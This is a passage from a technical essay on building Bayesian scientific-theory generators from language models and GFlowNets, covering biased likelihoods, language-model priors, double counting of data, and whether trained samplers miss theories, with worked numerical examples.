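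Evidence accumulates along with bias, so a bias does not always favor the wrong theory in the end. Suppose the correct theory predicts each observation better than its rival by 0.2 nats on average. A bias of 0.05 nats per observation against it leaves a net gain of 0.15 nats, so it still ends up far ahead. If its true advantage is only 0.03 nats, the same bias gives the rival a net gain of 0.02 nats per observation. After 1,000 observations, the rival's estimated likelihood is about 500 million times higher. Theories are most at risk when a rival makes nearly the same predictions, which is also when a scientist would most want a careful comparison.

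Treating dependent observations as independent has a similar effect. Imagine that researchers examine 1,000 dead fish for gill damage, 50 from each of 20 coves. Fish in the same cove share the same water, so their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the number of independent fish that would give an equally precise estimate of the overall rate of damage is

1,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 93

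Multiplying 1,000 separate likelihoods would overstate the evidence roughly elevenfold on the log scale. If the evidence from the coves really favors one theory by 3 nats (20 to 1), the calculation would give over 30 nats (more than 10 trillion to 1).

More data can even mislead exact Bayesian inference. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed this in experiments with ordinary regression, which involved no language model. The regression models assumed that the noise was equally large for every observation, but in the data it varied. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted toward ever more complex models instead of settling on the best available one. The assumption about noise was routine, and a language model would probably make one like it without comment when translating a theory into code.

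### Tempering and grouping

Tempering reduces the influence of a doubtful likelihood by raising it to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η at 0.1, a spurious advantage of 50 nats shrinks to 5, and the corresponding factor falls from 5 × 10²¹ to 148. Adding η to GFlowNet training requires only a small change to the reward. Hu and colleagues did the opposite in several tasks by sharpening the reward, although their exponent applied to the prior as well as the likelihood.

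However, tempering also weakens sound evidence by the same proportion. In the fish example, setting η to 0.5 would change the posterior of the leak from 0.24 to 0.36, that of the heat wave from 0.57 to 0.43, and that of the parasite from 0.19 to 0.20. The forecast probability of further deaths would rise from 0.42 to 0.51, closer to the 0.61 that the prior alone gives. If the original likelihoods were right, tempering has made the forecast worse. It also makes the prior more important, which doesn't help if the prior comes from a language model too.

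A fixed η delays the effect of a constant bias but doesn't remove it. With η = 0.1, a false advantage of 50 nats takes 10,000 observations to build up instead of 1,000. Tempering also doesn't change which theory has the highest likelihood, so a theory wrongly ranked first stays first. Grünwald and van Ommen propose SafeBayes, which chooses η from the data and tends to pick a small value when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. They call its results on their data "quite encouraging".

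Grouping is a more targeted remedy for dependence. One would score 20 coves instead of 1,000 fish, estimating how probable the whole pattern in each cove is under a given theory. This keeps the evidence from independent coves at full strength. But someone has to know which observations belong together, and that is not always obvious. If the researchers collected all the fish on the same hot afternoon, even the coves are not independent, yet grouping too broadly throws away information. The likelihood of a whole group is also harder to estimate than that of a single fish, because the model's estimate has to account for how strongly the results within a group should agree.

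### Learning a correction from known cases

When the correct answers are known for some cases, researchers can measure a model's errors and correct for them. Atwell and colleagues did this for priors, adjusting the posteriors to match, and report that it significantly reduced the inconsistency. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own most consistent answers, which removed most of its special deference to the user. Replacing a third party's opinion with the user's multiplied the odds of the favored outcome by about 3.2 before training and by 1.13 afterwards. But the training also made the model more responsive to opinions in general. Third-party opinions had hardly affected the original model, but they nearly doubled the odds in the fine-tuned one.

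Dixon's correction starts from the probabilities a model gives to phrases. In a medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Both mean that the patient is an urgent case, so the method adds them to get 0.60. A correction fitted on cases with known posteriors then converts the phrase probabilities into an estimate of the probability that the case is urgent, which can differ from 0.60.

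The companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), shows why the extra step is needed. In one record, GPT-4.1-mini had to classify a market as favorable, weakening or in crisis, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The evidence was strong earnings, tight credit spreads, easy funding, expanding activity and elevated volatility. All but the volatility fit the definition of a favorable market.

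| | Favorable | Weakening | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities | 0.349 | 0.651 | 0.00006 |
| Exact posterior | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000007 |

Dixon generated the evidence from a known probability model, so the exact posterior could be calculated. GPT-4.1-mini's odds between a favorable and a weakening market were wrong by a factor of about 255. The prompt asked it to choose one answer, so its token probabilities are only the probabilities that it would print each answer.

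Dixon fitted the correction on 240 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. He measured error by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The correction reduced the average error from 0.190 to 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.151 to 0.037 for GPT-4o-mini. Fitting on only 30 scenarios gave most of the benefit for GPT-4.1-mini, reducing its average error to 0.045.

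An error near 0.04 is a large improvement, but it is not negligible. In another record, the correction raised GPT-4.1-mini's probability for a favorable market from 0.03 to 0.81, when the exact answer was 0.94. The divergence between 0.81 and 0.94 is only 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the base of the logarithm, so the average error corresponds to a somewhat larger gap.

Dixon also put a set of posteriors around each estimate, sized on a separate batch of 100 scenarios to contain the exact posterior 90% of the time. On the test scenarios, the sets contained it in 94% of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 90% for GPT-4o-mini, but they were wide. If there were two possible states and the estimate for one was 95%, a set as wide as GPT-4.1-mini's would stretch down to 60% or lower. Repeating the question would not narrow the set much, because variation between repeated answers accounted for less than 2%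 of the squared error.

Token probabilities did at least contain useful information that stated probabilities lose. In a separate test on 200 market commentaries, choosing among four labels by token probability gave the correct label 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% when using the probabilities the same model stated when asked. Atwell and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities, so this advantage may not hold for every model and task.

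Both of Dixon's papers use the same 520 scenarios, so the second does not independently confirm the first. A more important limitation for a theory generator is that the models chose among three or four states that Dixon had listed in advance. His correction applies to the probabilities of those states given the evidence, not to the probability of data given a theory, and he says that new states, new kinds of evidence or new prompts require fresh validation. A generator that writes theories nobody has listed would need a correction that also works for theories on which it has not been tested. One could try to learn such a correction by describing thousands of simulated processes in ordinary language and comparing a model's likelihoods with the exact ones. The correction would work for real science only to the extent that the model's errors about simulated processes resemble its errors about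 real ones.

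## What prior over theories does a language model supply?

In GFlowNet fine-tuning, a theory's prior is the probability that the fixed language model would write it next. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to use a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to state the theory, regardless of how often people write about it.

### Both priors count bits

A language model's prior has the same form as the one Bengio and colleagues ask for. An ideal code for compressing text uses −log₂ p bits for a text with probability p, so a text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits. A language model's probability for a text is therefore 2 to the power of minus the text's code length.

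The difference is the language used to measure length. Bengio and colleagues cite Ray Solomonoff, whose 1964 theory of induction used the lengths of computer programs, but they leave the choice of language open. A language model's code gives the shortest descriptions to familiar sentences. "The lake is cursed" takes few bits because curses are common in stories, although a program that predicted whom a curse strikes, and when, would be long. A new one-line equation for the loss of oxygen in warm water would be short as a program but long in the language model's code.

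The 2026 design also requires every causal model to start with a probability above zero, since no amount of data can raise a prior of zero. A language model gives every token some probability, but deployed systems usually discard the least probable ones. As Aboulalaâ describes, a common method keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95. The system then can't write a theory that needs a token outside that set at any step. Users of several frontier models can no longer change these settings, so they can't restore the missing theories.

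### Typical text and true statements

A language model gives a high probability to passages that are typical of what people write. Aboulalaâ explains that when the model gives a token a probability of 0.7, that number is an estimate of how often the token follows such a context, not a degree of belief in a claim. Training pushes these probabilities toward calibration, because the training loss is lowest when they match the real frequencies, but they are calibrated for which token comes next, not for whether a statement is true.

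How often a theory appears in text can differ greatly from how likely it is to be true. Before the 1980s, most writers blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but we now know that a bacterium causes many of them. If 90% of the explanations written in 1970 named stress or acid, a model trained on them should name stress or acid 90% of the time. Its predictions would be badly wrong about what causes ulcers, even though they were perfectly calibrated to the text.

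Aboulalaâ concludes that calibration on tokens entails nothing about calibration on truth. That is correct as logic, but in practice the two are often connected. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and had another language model reduce each answer to a short form. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as the same answer, whose probability is the sum over all its wordings:

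p(meaning | question) = the sum of p(text | question) over all texts with that meaning

In tests of models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When 70% of a model's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model gives its most likely answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability to other answers would reduce the training loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. This argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

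The explanation also suggests where calibration should fail. The loss rewards agreement with text, so it leads to true answers where the text contains them, as it usually does for trivia. The argument assumes that the test questions resemble part of the training data, but nobody has written down the right answer to an open scientific question. Calibration also broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering, and after instruction-following training with reinforcement learning. A theory generator might well involve both. The main measure covers only the most common answer to each question, so a model could score well while dividing the remaining probability badly among less popular theories.

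### Paying for words

Suppose one text reads "A heat wave killed the fish", and another adds 20 tokens to it. If the language model gives each extra token a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits, the 20 tokens add 60 bits and make the longer text 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times less probable. The reduction is the same whether the tokens are padding ("as far as anyone can tell from the records that are now available") or describe a mechanism, such as the warm water losing its oxygen.

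Adding the mechanism should lower the theory's probability, because the mechanism could be false. If heat waves that kill fish do so through a lack of oxygen 80% of the time, the longer theory should be 80% as probable as the shorter one. The language model instead lowers the probability according to how improbable the added words are. A description-length prior would ignore the padding, because it depends only on the shortest statement of a theory. It would still lower the probability for every bit needed to state the mechanism, and the data would have to make up the difference.

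An observation that is twice as probable under the longer theory recovers one bit, so it would take 60 independent observations of that kind to make up the 60 bits and leave the two theories equally probable. A factor of 10¹⁸ could easily be too large for all the evidence about one lake to overcome, though people often reply to worries about priors that the data will eventually outweigh them. In a small regression in *LLM-BI* (2025), 100 data points did make the results nearly identical under priors written by a language model and by hand, but those priors were already similar.

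Dividing the total number of bits by the number of tokens would remove the penalty for length, but it would also let padding improve a theory's score. Stock phrases might take only 0.1 bits per token, so adding them would lower the average. Extra claims would also go unpenalized if they were written in sufficiently predictable language.

Rare words also lower the probability that a language model assigns to a theory. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) identifies a component of language models that reflects how common each word is regardless of context. Weakening this component while a model solved school mathematics problems improved its accuracy. The experiment didn't involve scientific theories, but the same tendency to favor common words would count against a theory that blames *Prymnesium parvum*, an alga that can poison fish. Its name is rare in ordinary text, even if the alga is common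 in that lake.

Sampling adds up the probabilities of a theory's paraphrases, as with the heat wave's twenty wordings. A theory with four wordings at 0.05 each therefore appears twice as often as a theory with one wording at 0.10, even though that one wording is the most probable text. Adding the four probabilities is correct here because each is part of the total probability that the model expresses the theory.

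It would be wrong to give each wording of a theory the theory's full prior. A prior that gives 2⁻²⁰ to every 20-bit statement would count a theory four times if it could be stated in four such ways. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues allows for this by treating equivalent programs as descriptions of one causal model that can all be true together, although the system has to learn which programs are equivalent.

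### Counting the same data twice

A language model may already have been trained on the data that a researcher wants to use. Suppose a published experiment makes the observed result four times as probable under theory A as under theory B. A model that initially assigned the theories equal probability should favor A by 4 to 1 after training on a report of the experiment. If the researcher uses those odds as the prior and multiplies them by the same experiment's likelihood ratio, the odds become 16 to 1, and the probability of A rises from 0.80 to 0.94 without any new evidence. Counting ten such experiments twice would give odds of about a trillion to one instead of a million to one.

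The harm this does depends on where the likelihood comes from. A program that expresses the theory contains no information about the published result, so it applies the full factor of 4 again. A language model that has memorized the result might give it a probability close to 1 under either theory. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and the odds would correctly stay near 4 to 1. The harm is therefore greatest when the prior comes from a model trained on the data and the likelihood comes from a source without that information.

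The same error can occur within a single procedure. Zhang and colleagues start with a set of theories that they treat as samples from the prior, but the language model writes those theories after seeing a batch of the data. One version of their method then shows the model its current theory's mistakes and asks for a revision. It accepts the revision with probability

min(1, likelihood of the new theory ÷ likelihood of the old one)

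The standard Metropolis–Hastings rule also includes the ratio of the two priors and a correction for how likely the model is to propose each theory. Zhang and colleagues omit both because they can't compute them, and acknowledge that the method no longer samples from the exact posterior.

As a simplified example, suppose that A should be held 4 times as often as B, and that the model, having seen the data, proposes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, whichever theory is currently held. Every proposed switch from B to A is accepted, but only a quarter of those from A to B are. The sampler therefore switches from A to B in 5% of steps and from B to A in 80%, so in the long run it holds A 16 times as often as B. If the model had proposed the theories equally often, without seeing the data, the switching rates would be 12.5% and 50%, which gives the correct ratio. In the real method, the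 proposals also depend on the current theory, so the distortion may differ in size.

### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers have long argued about a related difficulty. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915, and scientists took this as strong support for the theory. In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule seems to forbid this. As *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) states the problem, if evidence E already has a probability of 1, then for any theory T

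p(T | E) = p(T)

and the evidence cannot support anything. Being slightly less than certain hardly helps. Evidence can raise a theory's probability by a factor of at most 1 ÷ p(E), which is about 1.01 if p(E) is 0.99.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) defends one reply, that the probabilities in Bayes' rule are hypothetical. We should ask how probable Mercury's orbit would be if general relativity were true, and how probable if it were false, setting aside that astronomers have already observed it. Mercury's orbit then counts strongly in the theory's favor.

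Both problems arise because the beliefs used as the prior already include the evidence. In Glymour's problem, known evidence appears to give a theory no support. In double counting, the evidence counts once in the prior and again in the likelihood. The hypothetical reading solves the first problem, but it can cause the second if one applies it only to the likelihood and leaves the evidence in the prior.

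Einstein's case was easier in this respect, because nobody could have adjusted their confidence in general relativity before it existed. Similarly, if a language model invents a new theory, its training text can't have linked that theory to the data. But the model may have fitted the theory to data it memorized in training. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* warns that fitting a theory to old evidence can lead people to overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

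### Models that have not read the data

One can't divide out the extra factor, because nobody knows how much reading the data changed the model. Telling a model to ignore what it has read doesn't work well either. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a modern model to behave as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to the question only through cause and effect.

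A more reliable remedy is to train a model only on old text. One of the largest such models, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its developers used conventional software to convert scanned pages into text, because newer AI tools can insert modern facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM and a test based on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on historical text were worse at predicting descriptions of events around and after their cutoff dates, as they should be. The test also measures whether the models can recall the events, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff would reveal that later information had leaked into the training data.

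A training cutoff removes only the data published after it. A model trained on text up to 1913 could supply a prior for general relativity that is independent of the 1919 measurements of starlight bending around the Sun, but its training data may well include observations of Mercury's orbit. The model would also lack everything else people have learned since 1913, so its prior would be of little use for most current research.

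For current research, one can use a recent model on data published after its training ended. *InquiTree* (2026), a test of AI agents on research problems taken from papers, found that all but one of the models did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. *InquiTree* attributes this to weak reasoning about new problems, but the same pattern would also be expected if the models had already learned the older papers' results. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for proposing research ideas, checked for this directly by giving five models the titles of ten papers published after the system's cutoff for retrieving literature. None of the models recognized any of the titles. This is some reassurance, but a model may have learned a result without recognizing the title of the paper that reported it.

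### Keeping the knowledge

A great advantage of the language-model prior is that it contains real knowledge. "A tank leaked" and "A comet struck" are about equally long, so a description-length prior might treat them alike, but a language model has been trained on text about many leaks and very few comet strikes. The Scientist AI would instead get this knowledge from data, because it is meant to update on everything in its dataset. Pretraining already does something like this, so a language model's "prior" is better understood as a rough posterior given what people have written. That explains why it is useful and why using it as a prior can count data twice.

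This knowledge is most useful when data are scarce. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) proposes describing a problem to a model, such as the possible risk factors for a disease, and asking it for a prior on the effect of each factor. Asking for numbers avoids the penalties for length and rare words that come from using the probability of a sentence as a measure of confidence. The numbers can still be unstable. In *LLM-BI*, the suggested priors could change from one call to the next.

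Another way to keep the knowledge is to group texts by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Grouping also reduces the penalty for padding, because a theory's total probability includes that of its short wordings. But it requires a reliable way to judge which texts mean the same thing, which is much harder for causal theories than for the names of capital cities. It also doesn't correct popular mistakes or double counting.

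Replacing the language model's prior with a separate description-length prior would remove the influence of popularity and of data the model has read, provided that the code used to measure length doesn't come from a language model. It would also discard the model's knowledge of leaks and comets, which the system would have to relearn from data. Measuring length in English would bring back some of the old problems, because a theory such as "The lake is cursed" takes few words to state.

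The language model can also only propose theories, as the Explainer does in the 2026 design, while something else assigns the probabilities. Ellis did this when he weighted each distinct concept by a separate prior and its likelihood, so a concept gained nothing from being proposed often. The model's knowledge then helps it propose plausible theories, and its errors affect which theories are proposed but not how those theories are weighted. A theory that the model is 10¹⁸ times less likely to write than its rivals will almost certainly never be proposed.

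## Does the trained sampler find all the theories it should?

Even if the prior and the likelihood are exactly right, so that every theory has the correct reward, a sampler trained on those rewards may generate some theories too often and never generate others.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the loss is zero for every possible text, the trained sampler matches its target exactly. Because the Scientist AI proposed in 2025 would generate its own training examples, Bengio and colleagues expect computing power, rather than the supply of data, to limit how close it gets to the target.

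No training run covers every possible text, however. Developers observe an average loss over the texts they train on, and a small average can hide a large error. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that shows when this happens:

distance from the target ≤ c × √(2 × coverage ratio × average loss)

The distance is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences in both directions, and c is at most 2 when the loss compares whole texts. The coverage ratio is the largest value, across all texts, of a text's share of the total disagreement between sampler and target divided by its share of the training examples. If training never uses a text on which sampler and target disagree, the ratio is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

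Suppose there are only three theories, A, B and C, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. The target probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the sampler writes A with probability 0.666, B with 0.333 and C with 0.001. The loss on a theory is

½ × [log (Z × probability ÷ reward)]²

where Z is the sampler's estimate of the total reward. If Z is about 9, the loss is almost zero for A and B and about 11 for C. When the training texts come from the sampler itself, C appears once in a thousand texts and the average loss is only 0.011. When the three theories appear equally often, the average is 3.7. The sampler is the same in both cases, and its distance from the target is 0.47. The bound is 0.66 either way, because the coverage ratio falls from 500 to 1.5 as the loss rises.

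Even with good coverage, training approaches the target slowly. Under Hu, Chen and colleagues' assumptions, halving the part of the bound that training can reduce takes about four times as many steps. The rest of the bound depends on the network, because some errors don't affect the gradient that training follows.

Some networks can't represent the target distribution. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a sampler builds a graph and must choose between two results with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. A common type of graph network can't distinguish the two choices, so it gives each a probability of 0.5 however long it trains. Language models use a different kind of network, so this failure doesn't carry over directly. The paper also shows that errors in early choices can do more damage than errors in late ones. In a written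 theory, too much probability on one opening phrase takes probability away from every theory that begins differently.

### Missing a mountain or misjudging its shape

Bengio and colleagues compare the space of theories to a landscape in which height represents probability. The sampler has to map it by measuring the height of one spot at a time, like a visually impaired person with only an altimeter. They call it a failure of exploration when the sampler misses a whole mountain, or mode, and a failure of exploitation when it finds the mountain but gets its shape or peak wrong. In the dead fish example, the sampler would fail at exploration if it never wrote any version of the leak theory, and at exploitation if it wrote that a tank leaked but gave details that don't fit together.

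Bengio and colleagues expect failures of exploitation to be easier to handle. Existing methods can estimate how large a network's errors are and put an interval around each probability. They call this kind of uncertainty "computational uncertainty", because more computation can reduce it without more data. If the estimated probability of harm is 2% but the interval extends to 8%, a cautious guardrail can act on the 8%. But if the sampler has missed a whole cluster of plausible theories, an interval that reflects only errors around the theories it has found will be too narrow.

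To find good theories unlike any it has sampled, a sampler has to generalize from the ones it has. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) found that the functions GFlowNets learn have a structure that helps with this, but that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on examples they didn't generate themselves. That sensitivity is a concern because training on theories from elsewhere is a natural way to fill gaps in what the sampler finds. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) shows that generalization gets worse as the number of possible objects grows, and there are far more possible theories in ordinary language than possible objects in most GFlowNet experiments.

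Adding some randomness to the sampler's choices is a common way to encourage exploration, but it isn't always enough. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which a GFlowNet trained this way may keep drawing from a region it already fits well while misrepresenting other high-probability regions.

Bengio and colleagues propose seeding the search with all existing human scientific theories as a partial remedy. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee finding better theories, and that checking every possible theory would take an infeasible amount of computation.

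Seeding can make a large difference, as the 50 worked solutions did in Hu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, but it works best for general theories. The scientific literature explains how solvents, heat and parasites kill fish, but it probably contains no theory about this particular lake. The sampler would still have to combine the known mechanisms with local facts, and it could miss the right combination.

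### Why a sampler's own output can't reveal a gap

Return to the theories with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, and suppose the sampler never writes C. It can then write A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. An obvious test is to divide each theory's reward by the sampler's probability for it, because an exactly proportional sampler gives the same result for every theory:

A: 6 ÷ (2/3) = 9

B: 3 ÷ (1/3) = 9

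The results agree, so the sampler passes the test even though it misses C. The common value should be 10, the sum of all the rewards including C's, but nobody knows that sum. Drawing more samples doesn't reveal the error, because they are all A or B.

Even with an exact sampler, a theory's absence from a batch is weak evidence that the theory is improbable. A theory with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 299 samples. If a theory is missing from a million samples from a trained sampler, we can conclude that the sampler rarely or never writes it, but not that its posterior probability is low, because the sampler may not match the posterior.

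Some common measures of quality even favor samplers that miss theories. One of them, usually called accuracy, divides the average reward of the samples by the average reward that exact sampling would give, and counts anything above 1 as 100%. In the example, exact sampling gives an average reward of 4.6. The sampler that omits C gets 5, so its accuracy is 100%. A sampler that always writes A would also score 100%.

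Da Silva and colleagues observed the same problem in experiments. They trained two GFlowNet variants without a constraint needed for correct sampling. Both scored 100% on every task they were tested on, while a standard GFlowNet that sampled much more accurately scored between 81% and 97%. The flawed variants also found more high-reward objects during training.

Da Silva and colleagues propose a better test. It takes a small group of objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards so that each adds up to one within the group, and measures the difference. Averaged over many groups, this difference had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.99 when the objects were sets and 0.90 when they were sequences. The test was also up to a thousand times faster to compute, though they did not try it on language.

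The test would reveal that C is missing if a set contained both A and C, because their probabilities within the set should be 6/7 and 1/7, but the sampler's are 1 and 0. However, Da Silva and colleagues draw their sets from the outputs of a fixed policy. If that policy never generates C either, no set will contain C, and the test can't detect that it is missing.

Theories from other sources can reveal gaps in the sampler's coverage that its own outputs can't. For example, developers could take a published theory and compute the ratio of its reward to the probability that the sampler generates it. A ratio far above those of the sampler's own outputs would show that the sampler generates the theory too rarely. Developers could also leave some known theories out of the seeding and check whether the sampler finds them. This would measure how well it covers theories that people have already thought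 of.

### Causal diagrams, where the posterior is known

The best evidence that GFlowNets can match a posterior comes from problems small enough to solve exactly. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) treats a diagram of arrows between variables as the theory. Its GFlowNet adds one arrow at a time until it takes a stop action, and the reward is the diagram's prior times the diagram's likelihood. Five variables allow 29,281 possible diagrams, few enough to calculate the exact posterior probability of each. In 20 tests, each with 100 observations, the GFlowNet's probability for each possible arrow correlated strongly with that arrow's exact posterior probability.

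*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters with a Single Generative Flow Network* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to also sample numerical parameters, such as the strength of each effect. For five variables, the root-mean-square error in the arrow probabilities was about 0.018 and the correlation was 0.998. Seven other methods had errors between 0.215 and 0.357.

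These results are excellent, but arrow probabilities are not sensitive enough to rule out that the sampler misses some theories. Omitting a diagram with a posterior probability of 1% would change the probability of any arrow by at most about 0.01, which is less than the typical error.

With 20 variables there are about 10⁷² diagrams, so an exact comparison is impossible. The 2023 paper instead plots the sampler's log-probability for 1,000 of its own samples against their log-reward. An exact sampler would give a straight line with a slope of 1, and the observed slope was close to that. The sampler that omits C passes the same test. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, concluding that the approximation is accurate "at least around the modes it captures".

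The method also had trouble with larger problems and datasets. With 50 variables, the 2022 GFlowNet remained competitive with other methods, but its results varied more, perhaps partly because the network didn't fit the target well. Training also became harder as the number of observations grew. A large dataset concentrates the posterior on a few diagrams, so adding a single arrow can change the reward greatly. Rescaling the rewards would make training easier, but it would also change the target. The difficulty of training on more data is a serious problem for a theory generator, which should improve as evidence accumulates.

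Measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells provided a more realistic test. For one version of the data, which included experiments that disturbed particular proteins, other researchers had already calculated exact arrow probabilities. Deleu, Góis and colleagues measured how well each method's probabilities separated the arrows in an accepted diagram from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The GFlowNet scored 0.700, better than the 0.665 of a conventional sampler that explores by making small random changes, but well below the exact posterior's 0.816. The accepted diagram may contain mistakes, however.

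On another version of the data, the conventional sampler found a group of equivalent diagrams that scored higher than any the GFlowNet found, so the GFlowNet missed at least one better theory. Agreement with an accepted answer is a poor measure of coverage. On the same data, a method called BCD Nets came closest to the accepted diagram on average, but its 1,000 samples contained only two different diagrams.

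### Larger language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied GFlowNet objectives to larger language models, mostly to improve their mathematics and programming. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to match a distribution of answers instead of maximizing reward. They report 10.0% higher accuracy on mathematics problems than with GRPO, a widely used reward-maximizing method, and more varied solutions. An introductory figure shows a lower KL divergence from the target for FlowRL than for GRPO.

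Zhu and colleagues minimize the reverse KL divergence, which averages log (sampler probability ÷ target probability) over the sampler's own outputs. They chose it because they can draw samples from the model but not from the target. It is lowest when the sampler matches the target exactly, but it rises only a little when the sampler leaves theories out. If a sampler covers a share m of the target probability and samples the theories within that share in exact proportion to their target probabilities, its reverse KL divergence is −log m. Omitting a theory with a probability of 1% gives a divergence of 0.01, and omitting the leak from the fish example gives only 0.27. The KL divergence in the other direction would be infinite in both cases.

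Training on the model's own outputs has the same weakness when the loss is trajectory balance, a GFlowNet loss that compares whole texts. *PowerFlow* (2026) shows that when the model trains on its own outputs, the average gradient of this loss is exactly twice that of the reverse KL divergence. A method called "distribution matching" may therefore miss modes unless its training texts include some from modes the model doesn't already reach. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) separates exploration from learning, mainly for speed and scale, and a similar arrangement could widen the search.

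FlowRL's target also differs from a posterior. To keep training stable on long answers, Zhu and colleagues divide log-probabilities by the length of the answer. At zero loss, the model would then write an answer with probability

original probability × exp[length × (β × score − log Z)]

where β is a constant, the score rates the answer and Z plays the role of the total reward. If the quantity in parentheses is 0.01 for two equally good answers, a 100-token answer becomes 2.7 times as probable as it was originally and a 1,000-token answer about 22,000 times. The effect is small when all answers have similar lengths, but theories can be one sentence or several pages long.

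FlowRL also trains a small network to estimate log Z for each question. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced these estimates with random numbers, and average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% with the learned estimates. They conclude that the network contributes little to performance. These accuracy figures don't show how closely either version matched its target distribution.

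Liu and colleagues estimate log Z from a batch of the model's own answers instead. This makes training much more stable, and they applied the method to models with up to 235 billion parameters. But the estimate can't include answers the model never writes. In the example with three theories, A and B would both give an estimate of log 9 instead of log 10, and the loss would be zero even though C is missing. Liu and colleagues say their mathematical result describes the distribution they want training to reach, but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

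*GFlowPO* (2026) uses a similar approach on a problem closer to theory generation. It samples written instructions for a language model, favoring those that are probable as text and lead to correct answers on a set of examples. The paper claims convergence to the posterior only in the limit, and only if the training texts cover a broad enough range.

### Testing a sampler with invented truths

Simulation-based calibration, which Talts and colleagues described in 2018, can detect missing theories because it doesn't rely on the sampler to supply them. It has four steps:

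1. Draw a theory from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate data from that theory.
3. Give the sampler only the data, and have it draw several theories from its approximate posterior.
4. Choose a number that describes each theory, such as the recovery rate it predicts, and find where the true theory ranks among the samples.

If the sampler is exact, the true theory and the samples all come from the same posterior, so the true theory is equally likely to have any rank. With nine samples there are ten possible ranks, so repeating the procedure 1,000 times should produce each rank about 100 times.

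When a sampler is overconfident, the true value falls above or below all of its samples too often. If the posteriors are bell curves and the sampler's curves are half as wide as they should be, the true value will be higher than all nine samples in about 240 of the 1,000 repetitions and lower than all nine in another 240.

Learned posteriors often have this fault. *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans et al., 2022) tested several methods for inferring the parameters of scientific simulators, using a closely related check that measures how often the true parameters fall inside a region to which the learned posterior gives, say, 95% probability. Every type of method tested could produce overconfident posteriors, though combining several separately trained networks made the results more reliable. These problems had numerical parameters and working simulators, so there is no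 reason to expect verbal theories to be easier.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a sampler is exact. A sampler that ignored the data and drew from the prior would also produce each rank equally often when theories are ranked by a quantity such as the predicted recovery rate. Ranking theories by the likelihood they give to the simulated data would reveal the error, because the theory that produced the data usually predicts it better than a random theory does.

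The test is practical for Hu and colleagues' setup because a language model can easily write a story forwards. The fixed model could continue "The cat was hungry" with a middle and then an ending. A tester would hide the middle, give the trained policy the beginning and ending, and compare its samples with the hidden text. Because the fixed model defines both the prior and the likelihood, the hidden middle is an exact draw from the posterior, even though nobody can calculate that posterior.

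A test of scientific theories in ordinary language would have further requirements:

- The sampler must work for any simulated dataset without retraining. Otherwise, 1,000 repetitions would take 1,000 training runs.
- The likelihood must allow people to simulate data. Token probabilities and programs do. Probabilities that a model states when asked work only if someone can list the possible outcomes.
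- The reward must be the untempered prior times likelihood. Hu and colleagues sharpened the reward in their story experiment, so even a perfect sampler of that target would fail.
- Each theory needs a number or a yes-or-no property to compare, such as whether it blames human activity. If another model judges that property, its mistakes could affect the result.

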